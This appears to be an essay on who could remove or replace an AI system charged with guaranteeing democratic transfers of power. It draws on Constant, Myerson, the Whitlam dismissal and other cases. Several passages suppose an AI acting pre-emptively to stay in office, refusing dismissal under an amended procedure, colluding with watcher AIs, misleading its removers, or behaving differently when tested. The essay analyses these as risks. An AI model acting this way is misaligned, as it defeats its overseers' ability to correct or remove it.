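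Hegel, in *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law* (1802–03), objected that the government would still hold all the actual power, so it could set aside the ephors and their interdict. He mentioned a government that had recently dissolved a rival legislature. A man involved in the dissolution had judged that a supervisory council would have met with the same violence if it had resisted.

AI might give the ephors the power to enforce their interdict, which they lacked. If ministries ran on AI systems that obeyed the interdict, the government could not ignore it. But Hegel had another objection, which becomes more serious as the ephors become stronger. Ephors are private individuals just as ministers are, so the government has as much right to accuse them of betraying the general will as they have to accuse the government. Fichte's design seems to need ephors who are better than other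 people. Arrese Igor argues in *Moralidad y Estado en la filosofía política de Fichte* that it works only if they are virtuous, although Fichte wanted a theory of right that did not depend on morality. If an AI replaced the ephors, the design would depend instead on its makers having aligned it.

Hegel also argued that if government and governed can coerce each other equally, neither can act, and that arranging the forces in a circle produces the same standstill. A circle of guards can avoid this if its members hold different powers, as when voters can dismiss a government but cannot command it. A guarantor that withheld services from both the president and her challenger until they agreed could well cause such a standstill.

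The French-Swiss liberal Benjamin Constant, in his *Cours de politique constitutionnelle*, gave the task of removal to a king. He compared the legislature, the executive and the courts to three springs that must work together. When they collide, a force outside them has to put them back in place, because any one of them would use that force to destroy the others. Constant's king could dismiss the ministers, dissolve the elected assembly and pardon people the courts had punished too harshly, but he could not legislate, govern or judge on his own. In England, Constant's model, a law needed Parliament's consent, an act of government needed a minister's signature, and only independent courts could pass judgment.

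Constant also separated removal from punishment. He thought it a great fault in a constitution to make powerful men choose between keeping power and being executed, since a minister who fears execution will fight to keep his office. In his system, the king could dismiss ministers without proving them guilty of anything, and they became ordinary citizens again. In medieval Florence, by contrast, an emergency council with unlimited powers, the *balia*, could dismiss anyone, but it also imprisoned and executed people, and it became the main instrument of the Medici family's power.

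A guarantor's mandate could borrow both rules. It could allow the guarantor to remove the president from office but forbid it to arrest her, try her or give orders in her place. The courts would deal with any crimes later. Constant let the king appoint new ministers as well as dismiss the old ones. The mandate would have to leave out the power to appoint, because a guarantor that could choose the president's successor would be governing indirectly.

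Constant did not provide a way to dismiss the king. He relied on the king's interest in keeping the other powers in balance, and he added the limits because people do not always follow their interests. He also wrote that Carthage created magistrates to limit its senate, a court of one hundred to restrain the magistrates and a court of five to restrain the hundred, and that each new authority needed limiting as much as the one before. The king could not govern alone because he needed a minister's signature, but the same rule would restrain an AI much less if it could run the ministries itself without the signature.

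### Turkey's armed forces as guardians

Turkey's army had a far broader mandate. A law of 1935, which a law of 1961 renewed in substance, gave it the duty to protect and watch over the Turkish homeland and the republic. The duty did not come with a definition of a threat to the republic, and the generals supplied their own. They intervened against four governments in four decades:

- **1960.** Officers overthrew Prime Minister Adnan Menderes, whose party had won three elections in a row. After a trial they had him and two of his ministers hanged. The constitution of 1961 set up a National Security Council through which commanders could advise the cabinet, and it made members of the junta senators for life.
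- **1971.** The commanders threatened to take power, and Prime Minister Süleyman Demirel resigned. Parliament then amended the constitution to restrict civil liberties.
- **1980.** After years of street violence, General Kenan Evren dissolved parliament, citing the army's duty to protect the republic. The constitution of 1982 shielded the coup's leaders from prosecution and obliged the cabinet to give priority to the council's recommendations.
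- **1997.** The commanders used the council to present demands to Necmettin Erbakan, an Islamist prime minister, who resigned within months. The Constitutional Court closed his party the following year.

The army removed governments that voters had not dismissed, which is close to the reverse of what Popper wanted. It gave power back to civilians after each takeover, and in 1980 many Turks were relieved that the killing stopped. But the generals kept some power each time, and they answered to almost nobody. Voters did not lift the coup leaders' immunity until a referendum in 2010, and a court convicted Evren in 2014, when he was 96.

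The interventions did not keep Erbakan's movement out of power for long either. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former member of Erbakan's party, led a new party to victory in 2002. In 2013 parliament limited the army's duty to threats from abroad. Part of the army attempted another coup in 2016. It failed, and the government then used emergency powers to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees.

The generals' reasoning resembles what political theorists call militant democracy, the use of undemocratic measures against democracy's enemies. In *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI*, Simon raises the possibility that using AI to guarantee democratic rights would be an undesirable form of militant democracy and could backfire. How much an AI could justify depends on the wording of its mandate. An AI told to protect democracy could conclude that all four Turkish interventions were justified. If it were told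 only to make sure that a ruler leaves after losing the prescribed vote, it could not justify any of them, but it also could not intervene when an elected government jailed its opponents, as long as that government left office on time.

### How a narrow mandate grows

A narrow mandate may expand. Independent bodies staffed by humans tend to extend their authority beyond what their creators intended, and Rost expects more of this from an AI that surpasses every human institution. He considers an AI that has a constitutionally limited task and at least tries to carry it out. Its mandate can still grow in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy.

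One way the guarantor could gain power is through voluntary delegation. After it has handled several elections well, parliament might ask it to draw the constituency boundaries, then to police campaign spending, and later to settle disputes between ministries. Each step would be lawful and perhaps sensible, but together they would remove much of politics from the control of elected officials. Rost proposes constitutional rigidity, meaning rules that make it hard to give the AI new tasks. These rules would have to withstand majorities that want to break them and can cite the AI's good record. They could also prevent a country from correcting a mandate its founders drafted badly.

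The guarantor's role can also grow through a crisis. Suppose officers try to overthrow a lawfully elected president in the middle of her term. The guarantor's mandate covers only rulers who lose a vote, but it could stop the coup within an hour, and people would beg it to. If it succeeded, parliament would probably approve the intervention afterwards, and the next one would be easier to justify. Rost recommends agreeing on protocols before any crisis. These can cover the emergencies their drafters foresee, and could require the guarantor to stay out of all others. But a public that expected to be rescued might not enforce that requirement, and somebody would still have to decide which protocol applied.

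Unclear boundaries give the guarantor a third way to expand. A free election depends on newspapers, courts, the police and the distribution of money, so an AI charged with securing elections could find a reason to supervise any of them. Rost proposes an independent body to rule on where the mandate ends. By Hoadly's argument, that body would hold much of the power, and it would have to understand the guarantor well enough to tell when it exceeds its mandate.

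Its rulings would also have to be binding. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a draft law intrudes on matters better left to the member states. If the objections reach a third of the parliaments' votes, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may keep it. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, over a draft on the right to strike. The Commission did not accept their objections, and said it was withdrawing the draft because it lacked support among the governments.

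Rost thinks better institutions might solve the problem of growing mandates, although all three kinds of growth would happen at the same time. Designers can make growth easier to notice by limiting what the guarantor is physically connected to. If a guarantor has only a public website and copies of the polling-station tallies, reinterpreting a clause is not enough to let it start withholding salaries. Someone would first have to connect it to the treasury, and other people could see that work and object before it was finished.

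## Choosing who may remove the guarantor

Even a guarantor with few powers can break down or exceed its mandate, so someone has to be able to dismiss it. The remover might keep a guarantor that has gone wrong or dismiss a sound one, for example a week before an election that the president expects to lose. The risk of either mistake depends on whether the remover gains if the guarantee lapses, whether it can tell a faulty guarantor from a sound one, and whether it can resist capture by a ruler, and no candidate does well on all three.

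| Candidate | Does it gain if the guarantee lapses? | Can it recognise a faulty guarantor? | Can a ruler capture it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rulers | Yes, whenever they expect to lose a vote | With expert help, but they have reason to lie about what they find | They already hold the power |
| The legislature | The majority does, if it supports the ruler | Partly, through hearings and expert staff | Yes, through party loyalty |
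| A court | Usually not | Only if someone brings it the evidence | Slowly, through appointments |
| The voters | Not in the long run, though the ruler's supporters may want it to lapse now | Only when the fault is visible | Yes, by intimidation or a false count |
| A citizens' assembly drawn by lot | Same as the voters | Better than the voters, given time and independent experts | Hardly before the draw, more easily after it |
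| The company that built the AI | Possibly, through a deal with the ruler | Better than any other human body | Yes, through contracts, regulation or a takeover |
| A group of foreign states | Some do, if they like the ruler | Only if they have access to the system | With difficulty, but they may have aims of their own |
| Other AI systems | Depends on their goals | Perhaps best of all, unless they share the fault | Yes, through whoever trains or runs them |

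### What happens when a ruler can dismiss the guarantor

A president who can dismiss the guarantor is most likely to do so when people need it to remove her. The guarantor may predict this and try to remove her first. Australia and Tuvalu have a human version of this arrangement. In each country, a governor-general acts for the monarch, who lives in Britain. The governor-general can dismiss the prime minister in exceptional circumstances, and the monarch can dismiss the governor-general on the prime minister's advice.

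In 1975 the Australian opposition used the Senate to hold up the budget of Gough Whitlam's Labor government. The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, had mentioned to Prince Charles that Whitlam might ask the Queen to remove him. According to the transcript in the Australian Monarchist League's *Letter from the Palace*, her private secretary, Sir Martin Charteris, replied on 2 October that the Queen would take such a request badly but would in the end have to follow her prime minister's advice. The National Archives of Australia's *The Governor-General's periodic confidential reports to The Queen* (2020), an official list of the letters, confirms that Charteris's letter discussed the end of Kerr's commission. Later that month Whitlam joked at a dinner that the outcome might depend on whether he or Kerr reached the Queen first. Kerr reported the joke to the palace, and The Canberra Times' *Letters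 describe country on collision course of historic proportions* quotes him as adding that everyone laughed.

On 11 November Whitlam went to see Kerr to recommend an election for half the Senate. Kerr handed him a letter of dismissal instead, according to the National Archives of Australia. In a letter of 20 November, quoted in ABC News' *'Palace letters' between Sir John Kerr, Queen released*, Kerr explained why he had given no warning. If Whitlam had been given a day to consider his position, Kerr wrote, he might have used it to advise the Queen to dismiss Kerr, and each man would have been trying to dismiss the other.

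Kerr was defending himself, so the letter is weak evidence of his real motives. On the dismissal's fiftieth anniversary, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it a partisan ambush and said that the opposition had cultivated Kerr's fear of losing his post (SBS, *The Dismissal*). *The dismissal*, a paper by Madden and Laing (2025) for Australia's Parliamentary Library, describes the conduct of nearly everyone involved as still in dispute. But Kerr and his critics agree that he feared losing his post. Whether or not Whitlam planned to remove him, that fear gave Kerr a reason to act early and in secret against a prime minister who had not lost an election.

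An AI guarantor in Kerr's position would also have reason to act first if it wanted to stay in office to carry out its mandate. It might remove a president for what it expected her to do, before anyone else could see the evidence. If it didn't want to stay, it would wait, and she could dismiss it first.

In Tuvalu, a Pacific state with a parliament of fifteen, the governor-general had the support of a majority of members. A minister's death in December 2012 left the government and the opposition with seven seats each. Prime Minister Willy Telavi put off the by-election until the High Court ordered one, and the opposition won it on 28 June 2013. Telavi then pointed out that Parliament had to meet only once a year. His government failed to call Parliament for nearly eight months, apparently to avoid a vote of no confidence, according to RNZ's *Legality of new Tuvalu government hinges on court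 decision* (2013).

The governor-general, Sir Iakoba Italeli, summoned Parliament for 30 July. The Speaker adjourned it the next day, before it could vote on Telavi, because a minister's resignation had left a seat empty. Telavi and Italeli then tried to remove each other, though it is unclear who acted first. In AFP's *Pacific's Tuvalu wracked by constitutional crisis*, Telavi writes to the Queen only after Italeli has ordered his removal. But RNZ's *Tensions rise in Tuvalu as parliament meets against PM's wishes* (2013) cites an opposition member who said that Telavi had announced his plan earlier. In Pacific Media Watch's *TUVALU* (2013), Telavi says his cabinet decided to remove Italeli "because he's no longer in cooperation with the government".

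The Queen never confirmed the removal, so Italeli stayed in office. On 1 August the High Court of Tuvalu, in *Parliamentary Rules of Procedure* (2013), held that Italeli had validly summoned Parliament and that the Speaker could not use an empty seat as a reason to refuse a vote of no confidence. It did not rule on Telavi's dismissal. The next day the motion received eight votes, the minimum needed for a majority of all fifteen seats.

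If the Queen had followed Telavi's advice at once, he might have found a more obliging governor-general before Parliament met. A working guarantor will stop cooperating with any ruler who refuses to face a vote, so a ruler's complaint is not evidence that the guarantor is faulty. The Tuvalu case also suggests that a guarantor may need less power than it seems to. Once Parliament could meet and vote, it removed Telavi itself, so Italeli's order dismissing him may have been unnecessary.

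### Myerson's model of a ruler whose supporters can depose him

Taking the power of removal away from rulers still leaves open who should have it. The economist Roger Myerson argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) that even an autocrat benefits when other people can depose him. He asks why anyone would fight for a leader who will need them less once he has won.

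In his model, a ruler collects the revenue of an island until a challenger defeats him. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to fight them. The captains receive most of their reward after a battle, so they fight only if they believe he will pay. Whether they believe this depends on what happens if he cheats one of them. Under an absolute ruler, the other captains never find out, and he loses only the support of the one he cheated. If the captains meet regularly in a court, they do find out. A weak court can then refuse to fight for him when the next challenger comes, while a strong court brings him down immediately.

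In Myerson's numerical example, a ruler collects 90 a year, discounts future income at 5 per cent a year and expects a challenger every five years on average. He and each challenger have 30 captains, so he wins half his battles. Each battle costs a captain 5, and under these conditions a captain needs 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile. The ruler therefore promises his captains 75 a year in total and keeps 15.

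By Myerson's formula, keeping this promise is worth 100 to the ruler over time. If he faces only a weak court, he can break it and keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. The captains can work this out, so they would never have fought for him. If he faces a strong court, breaking the promise is worth nothing to him, so the captains can trust him. In this example, a ruler with a weak court cannot recruit anyone once his rivals have more than about 16 captains, but a ruler with a strong court can still recruit when they have 38.

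In this model, the ruler makes his promise to the captains, not to the island's population. Myerson points out that a ruler can cheat people without losing support if his court regards them as outsiders. A constitution protects the public only if the ruler's supporters would react to a breach as though he had cheated one of them. In a democracy, elections extend the court to the voters, although a leader still depends on a smaller circle that can watch him closely.

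A guarantor makes its promise to the public. If only its engineers and suppliers could depose it, it could stay in power by keeping them content while mistreating everyone else. The remover should therefore be the public, or a body that loses something when the guarantor fails the public. Its members must also be able to communicate with one another. Myerson argues that tyrants such as Stalin could abuse their own courtiers because they spread enough suspicion to stop others from acting together. A guarantor that controlled the country's communications could use the same method to keep its removers from coordinating.

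A court can exist without having any power. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. Similarly, a committee with a legal right to dismiss the guarantor might also need its own staff in the data centres, or keys that the guarantor cannot run without.

The model applies less clearly to an AI with goals fixed by design. Myerson's ruler breaks his promise because he would rather have the money. An AI that wanted only to uphold the guarantee would have no such temptation, so its promise would be credible without a court if people knew that this was what it wanted. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) describes the same difficulty with presidents. A well-motivated president has no simple way to prove his motives, because one with bad motives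 can say the same things. A guarantor's makers could offer more evidence than a president can by showing how they trained it, but they would still have to show that the training worked.

The threat of removal deters Myerson's ruler because he enjoys being in office. It would not deter an AI that did not care about staying in office, and an AI that cared a great deal might behave well only until it no longer needed anyone. The main reason to have the power to remove an AI is to correct mistakes, including a badly chosen goal that the AI sincerely pursues.

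The ruler in Myerson's model accepts a strong court because he needs captains before he can win, and he keeps needing them because challengers keep coming. The makers of a guarantor may likewise need public consent before they install it. But once installed, the guarantor might not need anyone's support, so the public's bargaining power over the choice of remover is greatest before installation.

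### Legislatures, courts, voters and assemblies

A legislature can question the guarantor's operators and hire experts to check the answers. However, in a parliamentary system the majority usually belongs to the ruler's party and would gain from the same lapse. Requiring some opposition votes would help. A legislature with the power to remove the guarantor should also be able to convene itself, because Telavi survived for weeks after losing his majority while Parliament was not sitting.

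Judges with secure posts have less to gain from a ruler's survival, and they can act quickly. Tuvalu's chief justice issued his ruling the day before Parliament was due to meet, without waiting to hear from every party, and put off the questions he thought needed a fuller hearing. But a court depends on the evidence that others bring. Rost recounts that in the Wisconsin sentencing case, the court could not make the developer reveal how the program worked, because the developer claimed a trade secret. The judges settled for warnings about the program's limits. A court might be good at deciding whether the guarantor had broken a specific rule, such as a ban on arresting anyone, but bad at deciding whether its goals had shifted.

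Voters have the most to lose if the guarantee lapses, since it exists to protect their power to dismiss rulers. But many may want the guarantor removed when it threatens a president they like. They can judge a guarantor that expels the wrong person or stops pension payments, but few could evaluate a report that its newest version behaves differently when it detects a test. A national vote also takes weeks to organise, and a dangerous guarantor would keep running in the meantime.

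An assembly drawn by lot could give more attention to such a report. Its members would have time to question experts, and a ruler could not bribe them before the draw because nobody would know who they were. Once chosen, though, they would be few enough to threaten one by one, and whoever picked the experts or ran the draw could influence the result.

A randomly selected assembly could also, by chance, have a majority who would side with the president whatever the evidence. If 49 per cent of citizens would do so, the probability of such a majority in an assembly of 150 is about 37 per cent. A much larger assembly would reduce this risk, as would requiring more than a bare majority. Assembly members would also lack an electoral mandate, so a president could ask why 76 of 150 strangers should decide what protects the country.

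### The company and foreign states

The company that built the guarantor knows it best. It has the training records, can run tests that outsiders cannot, and employs people who may notice a problem first. It can also retrain the guarantor, which is more worrying than the power to dismiss it. A company that wanted to please a president could release an update that made the guarantor slower to recognise her defeat, without having to shut it down in public.

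In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026), a political economist makes a similar complaint about an existing company, Anthropic. Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution for its AI model Claude, which tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The economist praises the document but denies that it is a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at will. The economist compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies did not bind his successors. A change of leadership or a hostile takeover could likewise end a company's good intentions.

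The essay proposes an outside board of five to seven members with a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board might also be able to delay a model's release by 90 days. A similar board could decide whether to remove a guarantor, using evidence supplied by the company, as long as the company could not dismiss its members or withhold information they needed. The essay concedes that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate the most advanced models. Until one does, a board would depend heavily on the company it oversees.

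A group of foreign states would be harder for one ruler to capture, especially if the states were rivals and had to agree. They could also keep the means of removal outside the country, where the ruler's police could not seize it. Some might still favor a president who sold them cheap gas over an opponent who would not, and they could threaten to remove the guarantor to win concessions from any government.

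Australia's experience shows that foreign involvement can cause lasting suspicion even when the foreigner does little. Buckingham Palace denied any part in the decision to dismiss Whitlam. But a week before the dismissal, Charteris had praised Kerr's handling of the crisis in a letter, and the historian Jenny Hocking told ABC News that such conversations had clearly affected what Kerr did. The constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey thought the same letters disproved theories of a British conspiracy. They were still arguing about it 45 years later, even though the monarch was legally Australia's own head of state. If several foreign governments switched off a guarantor just before an election, the losing side would have much better grounds for suspicion.

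### Whether people can judge the guarantor at all

All of these bodies need a way to tell whether the guarantor is working properly. Rost asks what happens when they have none. In his example of a superhuman AI with a limited constitutional task, people may legally suspend, replace or dissolve the AI, and they must reauthorise it periodically. He considers this arrangement inadequate if it fails any of six requirements.

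| Requirement | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for the AI's decisions? | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Accountability | Can overseers see what it does, demand justifications and impose consequences? | Failure that technical progress might remedy |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might remedy |
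| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might remedy |
| Resilience | Can government keep working if it fails? | Structural failure that better institutions might remedy |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and would persist however people built the AI. Some of the four failures are easier to address than others. A country could respond to the lack of resilience by using several AIs, for example. But he thinks existing theory cannot explain what it would mean to contest the decisions of an agent that outperforms everyone contesting them.

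He also finds that checks which work independently among humans fail together when overseers cannot judge an AI. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but legislators can still question its governors, compare inflation with the target and replace the people in charge. They can do this because they and their staff economists can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Overseers who cannot judge an AI cannot follow its published reasoning, evaluate its testimony or know when to penalise it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on the overseers' ability to judge, so they deteriorate together.

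Adding removers gives little protection against a guarantor that can mislead them all in the same way. This holds whether a country requires a legislature, a court and an assembly to agree before dismissing the guarantor or allows any one of them to do it. Additional removers are useful if they have different sources of information. For example, engineers might have direct access to the system, and citizens might have seen what it did in the last election.

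Sometimes people cannot understand an AI's reasoning because it is hidden, and better tools for inspecting it would help. In other cases, they could not follow the reasoning even if they saw every step. Rost acknowledges that if only the first problem existed, the failure of legitimacy would become an engineering problem.

A critic could call the evaluation circular. Its requirements come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and challenge those who govern them, and Rost applies these requirements to an AI he has defined as beyond citizens' understanding. He replies that the same requirements give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely satisfy accountability, for instance, while the sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. He also suggests asking whether each failure is the fault of the AI or of a theory that never had to cover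 such a case.

His first reply shows that not every institution fails the requirements. It does not show that his imagined AI could have met them, because he designed the example so that people cannot judge the AI. The result is still useful because it implies that the less people can check a guarantor's work, the more of these failures they should expect.

A guarantor might fare better than Rost's example if its task is narrow. He suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can judge the outcome without following the reasoning, and anyone can see whether a defeated president has left the palace. However, defeated presidents rarely refuse to leave, and a good guarantor would make refusals even rarer, so twenty years without one would provide little evidence of how it would behave when a ruler resisted or when it was itself dismissed.

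Existing institutions give some support to the idea that narrow systems are easier to oversee. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the same requirements to six current arrangements. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strong on accountability for AI medical devices. Most of these devices do one narrow job that FDA reviewers can still assess, and the agency can order recalls or withdraw its approval. The most advanced general models are at the other extreme, because some of them detect tests and adjust their behaviour, so even full access to their weights is not enough to establish how they will act. But Rost made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns as hypotheses. The companies' voluntary commitments, which cover some of the most capable systems, are also the weakest institution in his sample, so he cannot tell how much of the strain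 on oversight comes from the AI's abilities and how much from poor institutional design.

### Letting AIs remove AIs

Other AIs could perhaps judge the guarantor if people cannot. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals might check one another, which could help with resilience and non-domination, but he does not evaluate the idea. Such systems could read millions of the guarantor's decisions, notice a change in minutes and act faster than any assembly. If they watched one another in a circle, like Hurwicz's guards, there would be no need for a final AI that nobody watched.

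The benefit of having several AIs watch the guarantor depends on their failing independently. Suppose three AIs watch it and each has a 1 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a million. If half of each one's errors come from a flaw that all three share, the chance is at least one in 200, or 5,000 times as high. Systems from one company could share such a flaw because they learned from the same data or because the same engineer tampered with them. Buying from several companies helps only to the extent that their data and methods differ.

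AIs with no common flaw might still collude. Myerson's captains complain only when the ruler cheats them, since bringing down a ruler who pays them would end their income. A watcher could be in the same position if exposing the guarantor would lead people to shut down the whole circle. As long as the guarantor harmed only the public, the watcher would lose by reporting it. Designers could reward watchers for finding faults, but this would encourage false alarms, which a president about to lose an election would welcome.

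A watcher strong enough to overpower the guarantor might also be strong enough to take its place. A safer design would give the watchers a power that is useless for governing. For example, the guarantor's machines might run only while at least two of three watchers keep approving them, with no watcher able to give the machines any other order. The watchers could then stop the guarantor but not command the army, and could present their evidence to a court or a citizens' assembly, which would decide whether to dismiss the guarantor. A ruler would have to capture two watchers to stop the guarantor, and the guarantor would have to corrupt two to keep running after a fault. But even an honest decision to stop the guarantor just before an election would leave the country without one when the president had most to gain from its absence.

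## Replacing the guarantor without ending the guarantee

Stopping a guarantor just before an election is dangerous because nothing takes its place. A country could instead require replacement, dismissing one guarantor while installing another with the same mandate. It could treat abolition, which ends the guarantee and leaves no guarantor, as a separate decision under stricter rules. Whether this gives people both a guarantor they can remove and a guarantee that is not defeasible depends on what "defeasible" means.

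### Three meanings of "defeasible"

A citizens' assembly could have the power to dismiss the guarantor without giving the president that power, provided she can neither choose the assembly's members nor dissolve it. She might still gain control of the assembly, which is a serious practical problem, but keeping the guarantor removable does not contradict protecting the guarantee from the rulers.

A guarantee can also lapse by accident. The assembly might dismiss a faulty guarantor in March, expecting a successor by May, but if the successor fails its tests, there may be no guarantor in place when the president's term ends in June. Suppose a country votes every four years and most needs the guarantor during the 75 days around each vote. A 60-day gap that began on a random date would overlap with that period about 9 per cent of the time (135 days out of 1,461). Keeping a tested spare can close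 the gap without making the guarantor harder to remove.

The dilemma is strict only if the guarantee must be impossible for anyone to end, even the whole population acting together. Whoever replaces the guarantor could choose a successor that does not work, or one that secretly obeys the president. Preventing this requires a gatekeeper that rejects bad successors and that the people replacing the guarantor cannot override. But anyone who could replace the gatekeeper could install one that lets bad successors through, so nobody can be allowed to replace it. A circle of gatekeepers does not help, because together they could still admit a bad successor. So either some group can end the guarantee, or there is a power that nobody can dismiss. A designer who accepts Popper's criterion must therefore let some group end the guarantee and make sure that group is not the rulers.

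### The constructive vote of no confidence

Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, parliament could bring down a chancellor without agreeing on who should follow. In September 1932, Nazis and Communists, who would never have formed a government together, both voted against Franz von Papen. The Basic Law, the West German constitution of 1949, was meant to prevent such alliances. *Parliamentary system* (Maier, 2023) lists electing and dismissing the chancellor among the rights that make the government dependent on the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Article 67 of the Basic Law combines the two in one act, the constructive vote of no confidence. A majority of the Bundestag's members must vote for the successor, and the federal president must then dismiss the old chancellor and appoint the new one.

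In 1982 Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt in this way. Ten years earlier, Rainer Barzel had fallen two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, later wrote that the service had paid one deputy 50,000 marks not to support Barzel. When removal requires agreement on a successor, a few bribes may be enough to keep an incumbent in place.

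The rule also protects a chancellor whom most members want to remove, as long as they cannot agree on a successor. This is tolerable because a chancellor without a majority can pass few laws and will face an election before long. It would be much worse to leave a malfunctioning guarantor in charge of the army's machines while an assembly argued about its successor. The rules for a guarantor therefore need to let somebody stop it before anyone has agreed on a successor, which Article 67 does not allow for a chancellor.

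### How a replacement would work

Suppose the guarantor starts blocking payments by the ministry of health in a dispute that has nothing to do with elections. The remover is a citizens' assembly, and the guarantor's machines run only while at least two of three watcher AIs approve them. A replacement could go as follows:

1. **Complaint.** The opposition, a court or one of the watchers files a complaint that names the clause the guarantor has broken. The president may complain too, but she has no vote on the outcome.
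2. **Suspension.** Two watchers withdraw their approval, and the machines stop obeying the guarantor. Engineers keep its weights and records as evidence, and so that the assembly can reinstate it if the complaint proves false.
3. **Caretaker.** A second system takes over at the same moment. Different people built and tested it before the dispute began.
4. **Choice of successor.** The assembly chooses from a public register of candidates. The register closed before the complaint, so nobody can build a guarantor to suit the occasion.
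5. **Check of the mandate.** A body of certifiers confirms that the successor's mandate is the same as the old one, and that the successor applies it properly.
6. **Handover.** A single vote dismisses the old guarantor and appoints the new one. The caretaker keeps control until the new guarantor is running, and if no candidate wins enough votes, the caretaker stays.

The check of the mandate is the hardest of these to do well. Two AIs may read the same text differently, so comparing the texts word for word is not enough. The certifiers could put a thousand borderline cases to the successor and compare its answers with the old guarantor's. But if all the answers matched, the successor would probably block the health ministry's payments too. The successor has to differ somewhere, so the certifiers must decide which differences correct the old guarantor's mistakes and which change the mandate.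 They would then be interpreting the mandate, a power that Hoadly thought belonged to the true lawgiver.

### Where the regress returns

Replacing the guarantor still leaves the question of who checks the people who make and approve its successors. If one company builds every candidate, the assembly can dismiss any guarantor but must choose the next one from the same company. A secret loyalty built into every candidate could then survive any number of replacements. Having candidates from several companies would help, unless all the companies depended on government contracts and the president decided who got the contracts.

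The certifiers could also do harm by refusing every candidate. This would keep the old guarantor in office if it were still running, or make the caretaker permanent if the guarantor had been suspended. The register could reduce this danger by requiring certification in advance, when the certifiers don't yet know which dispute their decision will affect.

During the interval the caretaker is the guarantor, so somebody has to be able to remove it too. Giving the caretaker its own caretaker would start the regress again. The caretaker needs enough force to make the president leave if she loses. If designers made it too weak to be dangerous, she could have an ally file a false complaint shortly before she expected to lose, and face the weaker system on election day. The caretaker doesn't need discretion if it follows a fixed-date rule like the one that puts the speaker in charge while a result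 is in dispute. The watchers could still stop the caretaker, and the assembly could replace it.

These arrangements still require trust, but they divide it among companies, certifiers, watchers and an assembly, none of which can alone both dismiss the guarantor and choose its successor. The division lasts only as long as the rules that establish it. A parliament that could change those rules by ordinary law might abolish the caretaker and the assembly in quick succession.

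### An amendment clause that amends itself

The usual protection is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. But a parliament that wants to change an entrenched rule may first change the clause that governs amendments. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that such a clause cannot lawfully be used to change itself.

Imagine a constitution under which two-thirds of parliament can pass amendments. Parliament votes by two-thirds to require a referendum instead. Ross would set out the change as a deduction:

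1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, two-thirds of parliament approves it.
2. Two-thirds of parliament has approved the referendum clause.
3. Therefore the referendum clause is valid, so an amendment is valid if, and only if, the voters approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, but the two premises are consistent with each other, so the deduction cannot be valid. Suber explains in *Self-Application* why Ross would not be satisfied by the objection that the two clauses never apply at the same time. The new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old clause has to be a premise in the argument that abolishes it. Ross's own solution was an unwritten higher rule that authorises such changes, but nothing could then change that rule.

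Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that there is a contradiction but denies that it makes the amendment unlawful. Forty-seven American states have used their amendment clauses to change those same clauses, and no court has struck down any of these changes. He argues that if every valid rule had to follow from an earlier valid rule, no legal system could ever have started. Following Hart, he holds that rules are law because the people and officials of a country accept them. He concludes that law can tolerate a paradox but not an unchangeable rule. Even if a rule is written to be unchangeable, a later generation can accept a change to it, and the change is then law.

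An AI guarantor that took its mandate literally and reasoned as Ross did might treat a properly amended removal procedure as void and refuse to be dismissed under it. Its mandate should therefore require it to follow whichever procedure is in force, including one that replaced an earlier procedure. Express permission to replace the procedure makes the change lawful, which is all the guarantor needs to know, although Suber warns that such permission does not remove the contradiction.

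Suber also describes a method that doesn't require any clause to amend itself. A constitution can contain two amendment procedures, each able to change the other. Parliament might control one and the voters the other. This arrangement is circular, like Hurwicz's, and a ruler who captured one procedure could use it to loosen the other.

Suber's case against unchangeable rules rests on the fact that people apply the law and can stop applying it. A guarantor could change that, because its machines could go on enforcing a rule after every judge, official and citizen had rejected it. Such a rule would be unchangeable in practice, whatever lawyers thought of its validity, and until now nobody could build one. Suber considers truly immutable rules an undemocratic constraint on liberty, even when they protect democratic institutions.

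### Clauses that forbid their own amendment

Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, finds clauses that put some rules beyond amendment in 17 per cent of constitutions from 1789 to 1944 and in 53 per cent of those enacted between 1989 and 2013. He explains their force through delegation. The people make the constitution, using what he calls primary constituent power. They entrust a parliament or some other body with a secondary power to amend it, and they can attach conditions. An unamendable clause binds that body much as the terms of a trust bind a trustee, but it does not bind the people, who can still make a new constitution.

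On this account, parliament cannot repeal a guarantee that the people adopted when they founded the constitution, but it can repeal by amendment one that it added later by amendment, even if the text forbids repeal. In 1861 the US Congress proposed an amendment to protect slavery for ever, which never took effect. Roznai argues that if it had, a later amendment could have undone it, because a delegated power cannot bind itself.

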